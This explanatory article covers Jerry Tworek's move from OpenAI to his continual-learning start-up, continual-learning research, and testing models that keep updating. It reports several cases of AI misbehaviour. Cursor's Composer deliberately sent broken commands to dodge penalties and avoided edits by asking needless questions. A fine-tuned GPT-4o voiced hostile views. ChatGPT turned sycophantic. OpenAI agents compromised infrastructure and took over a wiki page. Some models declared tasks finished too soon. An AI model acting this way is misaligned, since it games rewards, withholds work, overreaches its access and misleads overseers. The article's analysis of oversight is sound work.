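| 3 (wrong) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Distance D from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 1.72 |

Both networks are right 98% of the time, but B has changed its answers far more, so it has probably forgotten more about clothing. D accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in language models with 3 billion weights. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original network's answers. So RL's advantage comes from changing the network's answers less, which other methods can also do.

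That is useful because RL needs a reward, and often only examples of good work are available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and at each word, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is the same model with extra information, so training doesn't change the student very much.

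The researchers trained one model on science questions, then on using software tools, then on medical questions. It learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning began to erase each skill as soon as training on the next one started. They also taught a model about natural disasters of 2025, which were too recent to be in its pre-training data. It got 89% of the answers fully right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

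A model given the right article in its context scored 91% and 100%, so for facts the extra training did no better than looking them up. The training also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained. Models with 3 billion weights were too weak to be good teachers, but the advantage grew with size up to 14 billion, the largest size tested. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's mannerisms and began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

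### Parts that learn at different speeds

After a transformer is released, its context changes with every word, but its weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats both as kinds of memory and proposes adding others that update at intermediate speeds. For example, one part of a network might update every 100 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every million. The fastest part can follow the details of the current task, while the slowest changes only a little. This resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and the neocortex, which learns slowly.

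Hope, an experimental architecture built on this idea, improves continual learning and the use of long contexts, and is still competitive as a general language model. *Nested Learning* explains catastrophic forgetting as a result of compression: a network with limited room has to discard some of what it has stored to learn something new. That can't be the whole explanation, because the flat-price model had room for both prices and still lost one.

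This approach is the closest of these to Tworek's interest in replacing the transformer. His laboratory hasn't published its method, so it is unknown whether the lab is doing anything similar.

### Which method works best?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, and none did best at everything. The table shows some of its results, mostly from one model with 8 billion weights.

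| What changed | What worked | What didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model had to learn three unrelated skills in turn | With self-distillation, it ended at or above its starting score on all three | Rewritten instructions lost nearly all of their gain on finance |
| Some facts in Wikipedia changed from month to month | RL taught it some of the changes without a matching loss elsewhere | With self-distillation, its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
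| It had to predict share prices from company reports, year by year | Self-distillation raised its accuracy on future years to about 62% | RL and rewritten instructions made its predictions worse |

Self-distillation appears in both columns because it keeps a model close to its earlier answers, which helps preserve a skill but hurts when a fact has changed and the earlier answer is wrong. This result is consistent with the natural disasters experiment, where the facts were new and didn't replace old ones. The comparison also used a modified version of the method that ties the model more directly to its previous state, so the original might have done better.

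RL failed on share prices for a different reason. A single company's share price is very weak evidence of whether the prediction was sensible, so the training often rewarded luck.

A model that had to cope with all of these changes would therefore need several ways of learning and a way to choose between them. Apart from ACE, most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so they don't test Tworek's suspicion that the problem needs research on a much larger scale.

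### A product that learns from its users

Cursor already updates its models' weights based on how people use its products. It trained its Tab feature on batches of user interactions, and now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round of training starts with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software turns users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it, into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the model's weights, and Cursor releases the new version if it hasn't become noticeably worse on a set of tests. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

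The reported improvement was modest. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also became about 10% faster.

Cursor needs very large batches to make any progress because people's reactions are such a noisy signal. Javed's complaint about Tab therefore applies to Composer too. When Composer can't fix a bug, the developer can't teach it the solution, though that is the kind of learning Tworek has in mind.

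### What a model might learn from its users

Composer picked up two bad habits from this training. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to send broken commands on purpose when a task was likely to go badly, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

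Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who want their work done will complain. That is probably true of broken commands, but the argument is less convincing for faults that users like or can't see. Someone may be happy with a program that runs and keep it for years without knowing that it has a security hole.

Nobody was trying to mislead Composer, but a group of users could reward bad answers on purpose. Unusual questions would be the easiest targets, because there would be few honest users to outvote the group.

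Even honest feedback can be hard to interpret. If a user replies "too long", she may mean this answer, all answers to her, or all answers to everybody. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central problem. A single reply can justify several changes, each for different circumstances, or it can be too unreliable a basis for any lasting change. A model that treated every reply as a general rule would soon respond badly to people who had never complained.

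Private information is also harder to delete from weights than from notes. If an agent has written a customer's diagnosis in its notes, someone can find the entry and delete it. Zhang and colleagues mention this as an advantage of notes, since privacy laws can require deletion. Weights have no such entry. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which their model now got every question wrong, and a median of 69% of the original increase in the log-probability of the fact's sentence was still there. A model could therefore stop answering questions about a diagnosis and still hold a trace of it. They didn't test whether anyone could extract such a trace, but a company couldn't safely assume that later training had erased it.

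### Testing a model that keeps changing

A company tests a model before release, and outside experts may test it too. Their reports apply to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) therefore argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing certification, rather than the computing power required.

*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a released model to keep its certificate while it learns. Companies often release a compressed model in which each weight is rounded to a 4-bit code, which has 16 possible values. The method allows only training changes that leave this released file exactly as it was, so the reports would still refer to the right file. But if the model has learned something, its behaviour has changed, and the safety tests measured its earlier behaviour.

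Training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A company that updated a coding agent and then tested only its coding could easily miss a change like this.

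Thorough testing takes a lot of work. If none of n independent test conversations goes wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, it needs about 30,000 test conversations with no failures, and it would have to repeat the test for every new version.

Frequent releases also give rare faults more chances to get through. One release every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault during the year is

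1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%

With four releases a year it would be 0.4%. The real risk per update is unknown. Small updates are presumably safer than large ones, but they would have to be several hundred times safer to make up for their number.

Tworek has spoken about the risks of more capable AI in general terms, for example when he recalled feeling uneasy about the early results behind o1.

### Checks before and after an update

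The simplest precaution is to test every update and block any that fails. Cursor does this, but its staff still had to find and correct the habits it describes after training had produced them. Tests can also miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a test blocks any update that lowers a safety score by half a point or more. Twenty updates that each lower the score by 0.4 points would all pass, and together they would lower it by eight points. Also comparing each version with the original release would catch the decline at the second update.

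The distance D could provide an easy-to-measure early warning, because measuring it requires only the new task and the original model. A company could run fuller tests on any update that moved the model unusually far. So far the evidence links D to forgetting on standard tests. It may be a poor guide to safety, since a large change in writing style can be harmless, while a small change in how the model handles passwords could be disastrous.

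If a bad update gets through, the company can go back to a saved copy of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and later said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The rollback worked only because the fault was obvious to millions of people.

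Restoring a saved copy also discards everything useful the model has learned since. If the company stored what the model learned from each customer in a separate LoRA update, it could remove one customer's update without affecting the others. This would help with private data and deliberate sabotage too, as long as nobody merged the updates into the shared weights.

But separate updates make testing harder. Cursor can compare two versions of Composer across many users, and OpenAI heard about the flattery almost immediately. If everyone had a personal model that never stopped training, as Engram's founders imagine, each version would have only one user, who might be the person least likely to notice that the model had learned to agree with everything she said.

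## What has Tworek built and predicted since leaving?

Within a month of leaving OpenAI, Tworek was raising money for his own laboratory, Core Automation. He wanted $500 million to $1 billion to build models that learn continually and need 100 times less data. The Information first reported this by the end of January 2026 in *Ex-OpenAI Researcher’s Startup Targets Up to $1 Billion in Funding*, and The Decoder relayed the details. AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*, a marketing post based on the same report, gives the planned model's name as Ceres.

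A hundredfold reduction in data would be a great achievement, but by Flapping Airplanes' estimate, models would still need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as people. If a current model trains on 20 trillion tokens, Ceres would need 200 billion, which would take a person about 1,100 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. The target could also refer to either the text used in pre-training or the examples a model needs to learn a new skill later. The second matters more to Tworek's complaint about failure.

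The long-term plans went much further, to "self-replicating factories", biological machines and eventually terraforming planets. These plans are better evidence of how start-ups pitch to investors in 2026 than of what the laboratory is working on.

When Core Automation launched publicly in April, it put more emphasis on automation. It said it would build "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting with its own research, The Decoder reported. It still promised new learning algorithms and a better architecture than the transformer, but AI agents would now do much of the work to find them. Tworek also said that deep learning research "is done". He probably meant that researchers have little left to find by trying variations on known networks by hand, since he had said earlier that current architectures could still improve but had limits.

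Tech Jacks Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation* names Joanne Jang, a former general manager at OpenAI, as another founder. Axios reports that other recruits came from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company describes its team as specialists in leading models, optimisation and systems engineering.

### The money

| When (2026) | Reported funding | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | $500 million to $1 billion sought | The first round came to much less |
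| Spring | $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion | Completed |
| May | $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion | Early talks |
| August | Up to $500 million, in a securities filing | Unclear whether the round closed |

The first round raised between a tenth and a fifth of what Tworek had wanted in January. Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel took part, according to Sacra's analyst profile *Core Automation* (2026). Talks about a much higher price began only weeks later. The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* describes the company as six weeks old at that point, evidently counting from the April launch rather than from January.

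The $4 billion that Sacra lists as the latest valuation was an asking price, and Sacra also says the talks were at an early stage. The terms would have been very good for Tworek. If both valuations include the new money, the first investors paid $100 million for a tenth of the company, and the next would pay $500 million for an eighth. Core Automation hadn't released a product in between, so the higher price must have reflected its recruits, its founder's record and investors' appetite for this kind of laboratory.

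The second round also matters for the research, because Tworek suspects that continual learning needs large-scale experiments. If each AI chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 5,700 chips for a year, leaving nothing for salaries. Another $500 million would pay for about 28,500 more.

Nvidia's investment doesn't necessarily mean it has confidence in the science. Sacra points out that Nvidia often invests in start-ups that are likely to buy its chips. Nvidia can therefore gain from Core Automation's spending even if the new learning algorithms never work.

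In May the company had no product, no prices and no way for outsiders to use its models. Through the summer it did not announce a finished version of Ceres or publish any results that would let people judge its learning algorithms.

### How the laboratory is supposed to improve itself

Sacra describes the plan as a loop:

1. A researcher picks out a repetitive task, such as summarising earlier papers, setting up an experiment or finding a bug.
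2. An agent carries it out.
3. People review what worked and what didn't.
4. They use what they have learned to build better agents, and hand over more of the work.

People still choose the hypotheses and make the main decisions about architecture. The laboratory is the first user of its own tools and would sell them later.

This is attractive because the gains can build on one another. Suppose the first version of the agents takes four weeks to build, with three weeks of work by agents and one of human review, and each new version shortens the agents' part by 10%. Ten versions would take about 29 weeks instead of 40. But by the tenth, the agents would need only 1.2 weeks, so review would take up nearly half the cycle and speeding up the agents further would help less and less.

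Tworek expects this too. According to AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, a newsletter item about a summer 2026 conversation with him, his main point was that the bottleneck is shifting from producing work to checking it. Agents can write more code and propose more ideas than people can inspect. He said, "There is no way to outsource your understanding."

He also said that "the era of evals is done", meaning that developers can no longer learn enough from fixed tests and should judge a system by whether it keeps improving in use. That fits his case for continual learning, but it is an awkward standard for a laboratory with no outside customers. Core Automation has to rely mainly on its own opinion of whether its research is going better, whereas Cursor could count how often programmers kept its model's edits, though that data was noisy.

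The loop isn't continual learning in Tworek's sense, either, because the agents don't update their own knowledge when an experiment fails. People notice the failure, decide what it means and build the lesson into the next version, much as other AI companies do.

### What agents did in a programming contest

In June 2026, Core Automation and GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, ran a contest designed for this kind of automated research. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp, one of the 183 entrants, describes in detail which parts an agent handled and where it needed help.

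The task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, for splitting a square table of numbers A into two others:

A = QR

The columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Some methods of training neural networks use calculations like this to shape each update to the weights, so a faster version could make training cheaper.

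The rules required a method based on reflections. Each step treats a column x as an arrow and reflects it so that its lower entries become zero. If v is the column minus its target, the reflection is

new x = x − 2 (v·x / v·v) v

where v·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The column (12, 6, −4) has length 14, and a reflection can't change its length, so one possible target is (−14, 0, 0). That makes v equal to (26, 6, −4). Then v·x is 364 and v·v is 728, so the formula subtracts v exactly once and gives (−14, 0, 0).

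Each reflection also changes every column to its right, so the next can't begin until it has finished. This is a poor fit for GPUs, which are fast when they can do many calculations at once. The standard fix is to work through a narrow panel of 32 or 64 columns in order, then apply the combined effect of the panel's reflections to the rest of the table in a few large multiplications.

The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, had already learned this remedy. It could write a kernel, submit it, read the timings and try again without help, sometimes overnight. It made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. The average running time fell from about 419,000 microseconds to 1,805, a 232-fold improvement, though the starting point was a general-purpose library routine that left plenty of room for improvement. sankalp, who had never done such work professionally, finished twelfth, one place behind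 a principal engineer at Nvidia.

Most of the improvement came early. The agent reached 5,000 microseconds within a day on the 512 × 512 tables, which counted most in the score. Once below about 3,000 microseconds, it began adjusting the same settings repeatedly and submitting small variations on one idea.

The agent started making progress again partly because sankalp changed how it judged new ideas. It had been comparing every new kernel with the single best one so far. Very different designs usually start out slower, so the agent kept discarding them before it had improved them. Under the new instructions, it kept three to five candidates at once. Consulting a second model and telling the agent to take more risks also helped. When none of that worked, sankalp suggested a direction.

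The same conflict between exploration and exploitation appears here within a single agent. Without intervention, the agent refined what already worked, as Tworek says the large AI companies do. He could fairly cite it as an example of a model getting stuck. But changing its written instructions helped fix the problem, and its weights stayed the same.

The contest also suited agents about as well as any research task could. A program checked every answer, speed was the only goal, and the organisers paid for most of the trials. Testing a new architecture is very different. At the same assumed rent, a test using 1,000 chips for a day would cost $48,000, and 1,500 such tests would cost $72 million, most of Core Automation's first funding round.

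### From a month to a day

In an August 2026 interview with MTS, Tworek said that an experiment cycle that used to take a month now took a day. He made the claim in the same month as the filing to raise up to $500 million, and no published measurement supports it. It is still believable for some kinds of work. If the code for an experiment takes three weeks to write and debug, and the experiment then runs overnight, agents might shorten the cycle that much.

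But if the whole cycle fits into a day, the training run must take less than a day. Agents can prepare a run faster, but they can't make the chips finish a month-long run in a day. The claim must therefore be about fairly small experiments, which can't settle whether a new architecture will beat the transformer at full size.

A cycle time also says nothing about how many cycles a discovery needs. Someone still has to choose the question, decide whether a surprising result is real and work out what to try next. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the slow parts matter. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

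1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Cutting experiments from a month to a day makes s about 30. If experiments took up 60% of a project's time, the project would go 2.4 times as fast. If they took up 90%, it would go 7.7 times as fast. Either would be a large gain for a small laboratory, though much less than thirtyfold.

### His forecasts

Tworek has changed his mind in public about how AGI will arrive, and his dates have become more specific.

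| Source | Forecast | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tworek, an earlier belief he described in January 2026 | Scaling up RL will lead directly to AGI | None given |
| Tworek, January 2026 | AGI is possible, with continual learning as the main requirement | By 2029 |
| Tworek, August 2026 | People will stop mattering in AI research within two years | About August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

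Tworek had given up the first view by January. The Decoder reported the second from his exit interview. The two later forecasts are consistent if automated researchers come first and then find the missing method of continual learning. They would have between a few months and about a year to find it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, every author now expects such a system in 2027. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Tworek thinks today's models are missing something essential, yet his date is only about a year later than that of forecasters known for short timelines. The gap may be smaller still, because his bar sounds higher. A laboratory with an AI as good as its best researcher might still get more done with people than without them.

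Tworek and OpenAI disagreed about what to research, but they seem to agree fairly closely about how soon machines will be doing it. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, which is also within a few months of his date.

The best outside evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

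Tworek's thirtyfold figure describes his experiment cycle and METR's doubling describes the overall pace, so both could be right. By Amdahl's law, experiments that run 30 times faster would double the pace of a whole project if they had taken up 52% of its time. Anthropic also trains very large models, whose longest runs agents can't shorten much, whereas a small laboratory may spend more of its time on experiments that finish in a day.

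METR's figure supports short timelines for research that resembles the kernel contest, with a clear task and a dependable score. It is less informative about research taste or whether anyone is close to continual learning. The AI Futures Project's forecast also relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast and METR's estimate aren't fully independent reasons to expect automation soon.

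Tworek's August forecast will be hard to score because labs may keep people on for legal or safety reasons after their ideas have stopped helping. A fairer test would give the same agents the same open research problems with and without human guidance. According to sankalp, guidance still made a difference in June 2026, even on a problem with a perfect checker.

### Can limited models find what they lack?

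Tworek is using today's models to look for their replacement, which doesn't in itself contradict his criticism of them. A model that can't learn from its failures can still write code, run experiments and summarise the results for people who can learn from them. Under the plan as Sacra describes it, people supply the hypotheses, so the agents don't need the ability he says they lack.

It is harder to reconcile with his forecast. If people stop mattering by August 2028, agents will also have to choose the research directions. That could happen because someone solves continual learning first, in which case the forecast depends on a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. Or it could happen with models much like today's, with fixed weights and better notes. Models that never update their knowledge would then be doing original research without people, including the search for new learning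 methods, and it would be hard to keep calling them fundamentally limited.

Tworek's best defense would be that research is a special case, because experiments provide the feedback that most jobs lack. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture supports this, but a proof checker gives a definite answer, which an experiment may not. A new learning algorithm may fail because the idea is bad, the settings are wrong or the test was too small, and an agent that can't tell which may abandon a good idea or spend its budget on a bad one.

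Tworek's laboratory has one advantage over OpenAI in this search because its people are deliberately pointing the agents away from the standard recipe, but it works at a smaller scale than its largest competitors. Sacra notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to improve algorithms, already runs across Google's infrastructure, and Google has far more chips to test what it finds. Sacra also sees a risk that the large companies will absorb ideas like Tworek's before his money runs out. If agents really do make experiments 30 times faster, his competitors will get the same speedup and can afford to run many more experiments.

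## How has OpenAI's research fared without him?

OpenAI had a very good year after Tworek left. By early December 2026 it had released a new generation of models, published hundreds of new results in mathematics and announced that it had an automated research intern. Pachocki had bet that pre-training and RL would keep improving the existing kind of model, and so far he seems to have been right. Tworek also expected these models to improve, but he thought they would still fall short of AGI, and that prediction is harder to check after eleven months.

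| When (2026) | What OpenAI released or announced |
| --- | --- |
| May | A disproof of a conjecture in geometry by Paul Erdős |
| By August | Ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 September | An "automated research intern" |
| 6 October | 372 more results in mathematics and computer science |
| 26 October | Further results |
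| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 24 November | Results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits |

### The new models

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

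The second score bears directly on Tworek's complaint. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. A model that always stuck with its first idea would do badly. But the games are short and respond to every move, so a high score doesn't show that a model could recover from a mistake that took weeks to notice.

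OpenAI's models improved less at everyday computer use. InfoQ (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). But Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that the model declared finished too soon. OpenAI thought some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements, though it accepted that there was still work to do. In January, Tworek had described models getting stuck in loops like these, and the problem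 remained despite the year's best benchmark scores.

### Has OpenAI changed its approach?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a replacement for the transformer, or a model that updates its own weights while in use. It credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, RL and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Pre-training and RL are the methods Pachocki defended in the spring.

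GPT-6.2 Astra is still a static model in Tworek's sense. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives its knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, six months before its release, so it has no information about OpenAI's October proofs unless it looks them up or someone puts them in its context. Customers can't train it further on their own material because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for it, but they can put a lot of material in its context, which holds 1,050,000 tokens.

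OpenAI also introduced an experimental context mechanism in GPT-6 Astra, according to InfoQ. This fits Pachocki's view that learning in context is a form of continual learning.

In the spring interview that The Transcript Desk published, he also said his priority had been teaching a model to reason in its own words, followed by giving it tools, then sight and eventually a physical body. His list didn't include a model that could keep changing its weights.

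### A problem about points

The May result is a good example of what these models can now do, because OpenAI disclosed the exact claim and something about the system. The result concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart gives nearly 2n pairs, since each point away from the edge has four partners and each pair has two members. A finer grid does better. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, two points are one unit apart whenever

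a² + b² = 25

where a and b are the numbers of steps across and up. The solutions include 5 and 0 as well as 3 and 4. Counting every direction there are 12, so most points in a large grid have 12 partners and the total is nearly 6n. Still finer grids can give more, but the number of partners grows very slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In symbols, the number of pairs would never exceed n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI's model disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least

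n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero, according to the announcement shared by tedsanders in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. The original proof didn't give a value for δ. If it were 0.01, n would have to be about 10^100 before n^δ reached 10, so the discovery matters for the theory and not for anyone arranging points. But n^δ keeps growing as a fixed power of n, which Erdős had thought impossible.

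The model found the arrangement by building a grid in a higher dimension, with symmetries that put more pairs at the right distance. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model, an internal language model trained for general reasoning, produced hundreds of pages of argument after the team asked whether Erdős was right. OpenAI was testing the unreleased model at the time, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

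This result is strong evidence for Pachocki's side, because OpenAI hadn't built a special system for geometry and the model still reached an idea that mathematicians had missed for decades. In the spring, Pachocki had said that his models had so far produced only minor ideas and that he was looking for truly new ones.

### 372 results

The October release was much larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counted 722 papers, which OpenAI had sorted into 372 groups after giving its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

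Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection in *On mass-produced math* and found that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for work at this level.

About 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%, were therefore fully solved, which is a very high rate for open research problems. The work was also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results.

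The release is less clear evidence about learning from failure. If the agent started each problem afresh, as the single prompts suggest, nothing it worked out on one problem could help it with the next. A mathematician who spent years on several thousand problems would have learned techniques from the earlier ones. OpenAI's method still succeeded hundreds of times without this, perhaps because the model had already learned so many techniques in training. It may also have failed on problems it could have solved with a lesson from a related one.

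### The automated researcher

OpenAI's more ambitious goal is a system that can do AI research. Its targets were an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Altman called both "plausible" in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the first target by its own measurements.

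OpenAI defines an AI research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

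The definition doesn't say how often the intern has to succeed or how much help it may have, which makes the target easier to meet. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. This matters for the old disagreement because someone who wants to replace the transformer mainly needs help deciding what to try.

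A second report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, examined where agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used this data to argue that real research is going much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts imply. One such estimate was that agents can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from real work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. That is compatible with agents succeeding at nearly half of the longer tasks, because 80% is a much stricter standard. Some of the failed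 tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, but an agent that is dependable only on 12-minute tasks still needs close supervision.

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported a separate incident that OpenAI hadn't made public, in which a group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

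In August, further security restrictions cut the chips used for RL on Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. This fits Pachocki's argument that smaller projects will absorb any computing power he doesn't reserve. But the figures cover only RL, so they don't show whether anyone testing a new architecture got any of the freed chips.

### Departures and rivals

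OpenAI continued to lose senior people in 2026, including its former product chief and the head of Sora. The departures of people who, like Tworek, left to work on continual learning lend some support to his view that researchers with such ideas have to go elsewhere.

The departures are weak evidence that OpenAI's research suffered. The product chief and the Sora head didn't run the work on pre-training or RL for language models, and OpenAI was also hiring. A company with thousands of employees will lose several well-known ones in most years.

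Rivals offer a better comparison. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances in mathematics. Williams reported that in November independent mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, but this was a single test that OpenAI chose, and Fable's score left out nine tasks. Naam also considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead in using AI for research, but Anthropic hasn't published enough data for outsiders to tell.

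A lead for Anthropic wouldn't help Tworek's case much, because as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic uses the same general approach as OpenAI. If Anthropic is ahead, OpenAI may have carried out that approach less well, but the approach still works.

### What eleven months can show

A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely under the first. In numbers,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if A is right / chance of the result if B is right)

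Suppose someone thought the existing approach was as likely as not to be able to reach AGI. She might give a year as good as this an 80% chance if it could and a 50% chance if it couldn't, since Tworek expected improvement too. Her confidence in the existing approach would then rise from 50% to about 62%, or further if her second estimate were lower. Tworek hadn't said that transformers were about to stop improving, but a reader who thought he had should change her mind a lot more.

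Tworek may also deserve some credit for this year's success. He ran the Reasoning Models team until January, and GPT-6 Astra came out eight months later. OpenAI says the model combines years of research, including work on RL, which he helped establish there. If losing him has slowed OpenAI down, the effect may not show until a later generation of models.

The success of OpenAI's approach also doesn't show that Tworek's was worse, because the company didn't run his experiment and nobody knows what the result would have been. OpenAI might have been able to pursue both. If he had needed 2% of its chips, it could probably have tested his idea and still produced nearly all of this year's results, but if he had needed 30%, GPT-6 Astra might have come out much later.

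OpenAI's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether even the successes support its own approach or Tworek's. According to Leech and colleagues, it published prompts for only ten of the October results, together with summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* identifies the system only as an "internal frontier model". That could be an ordinary transformer with more training, or it could include the kind of architectural change Tworek wanted to explore.
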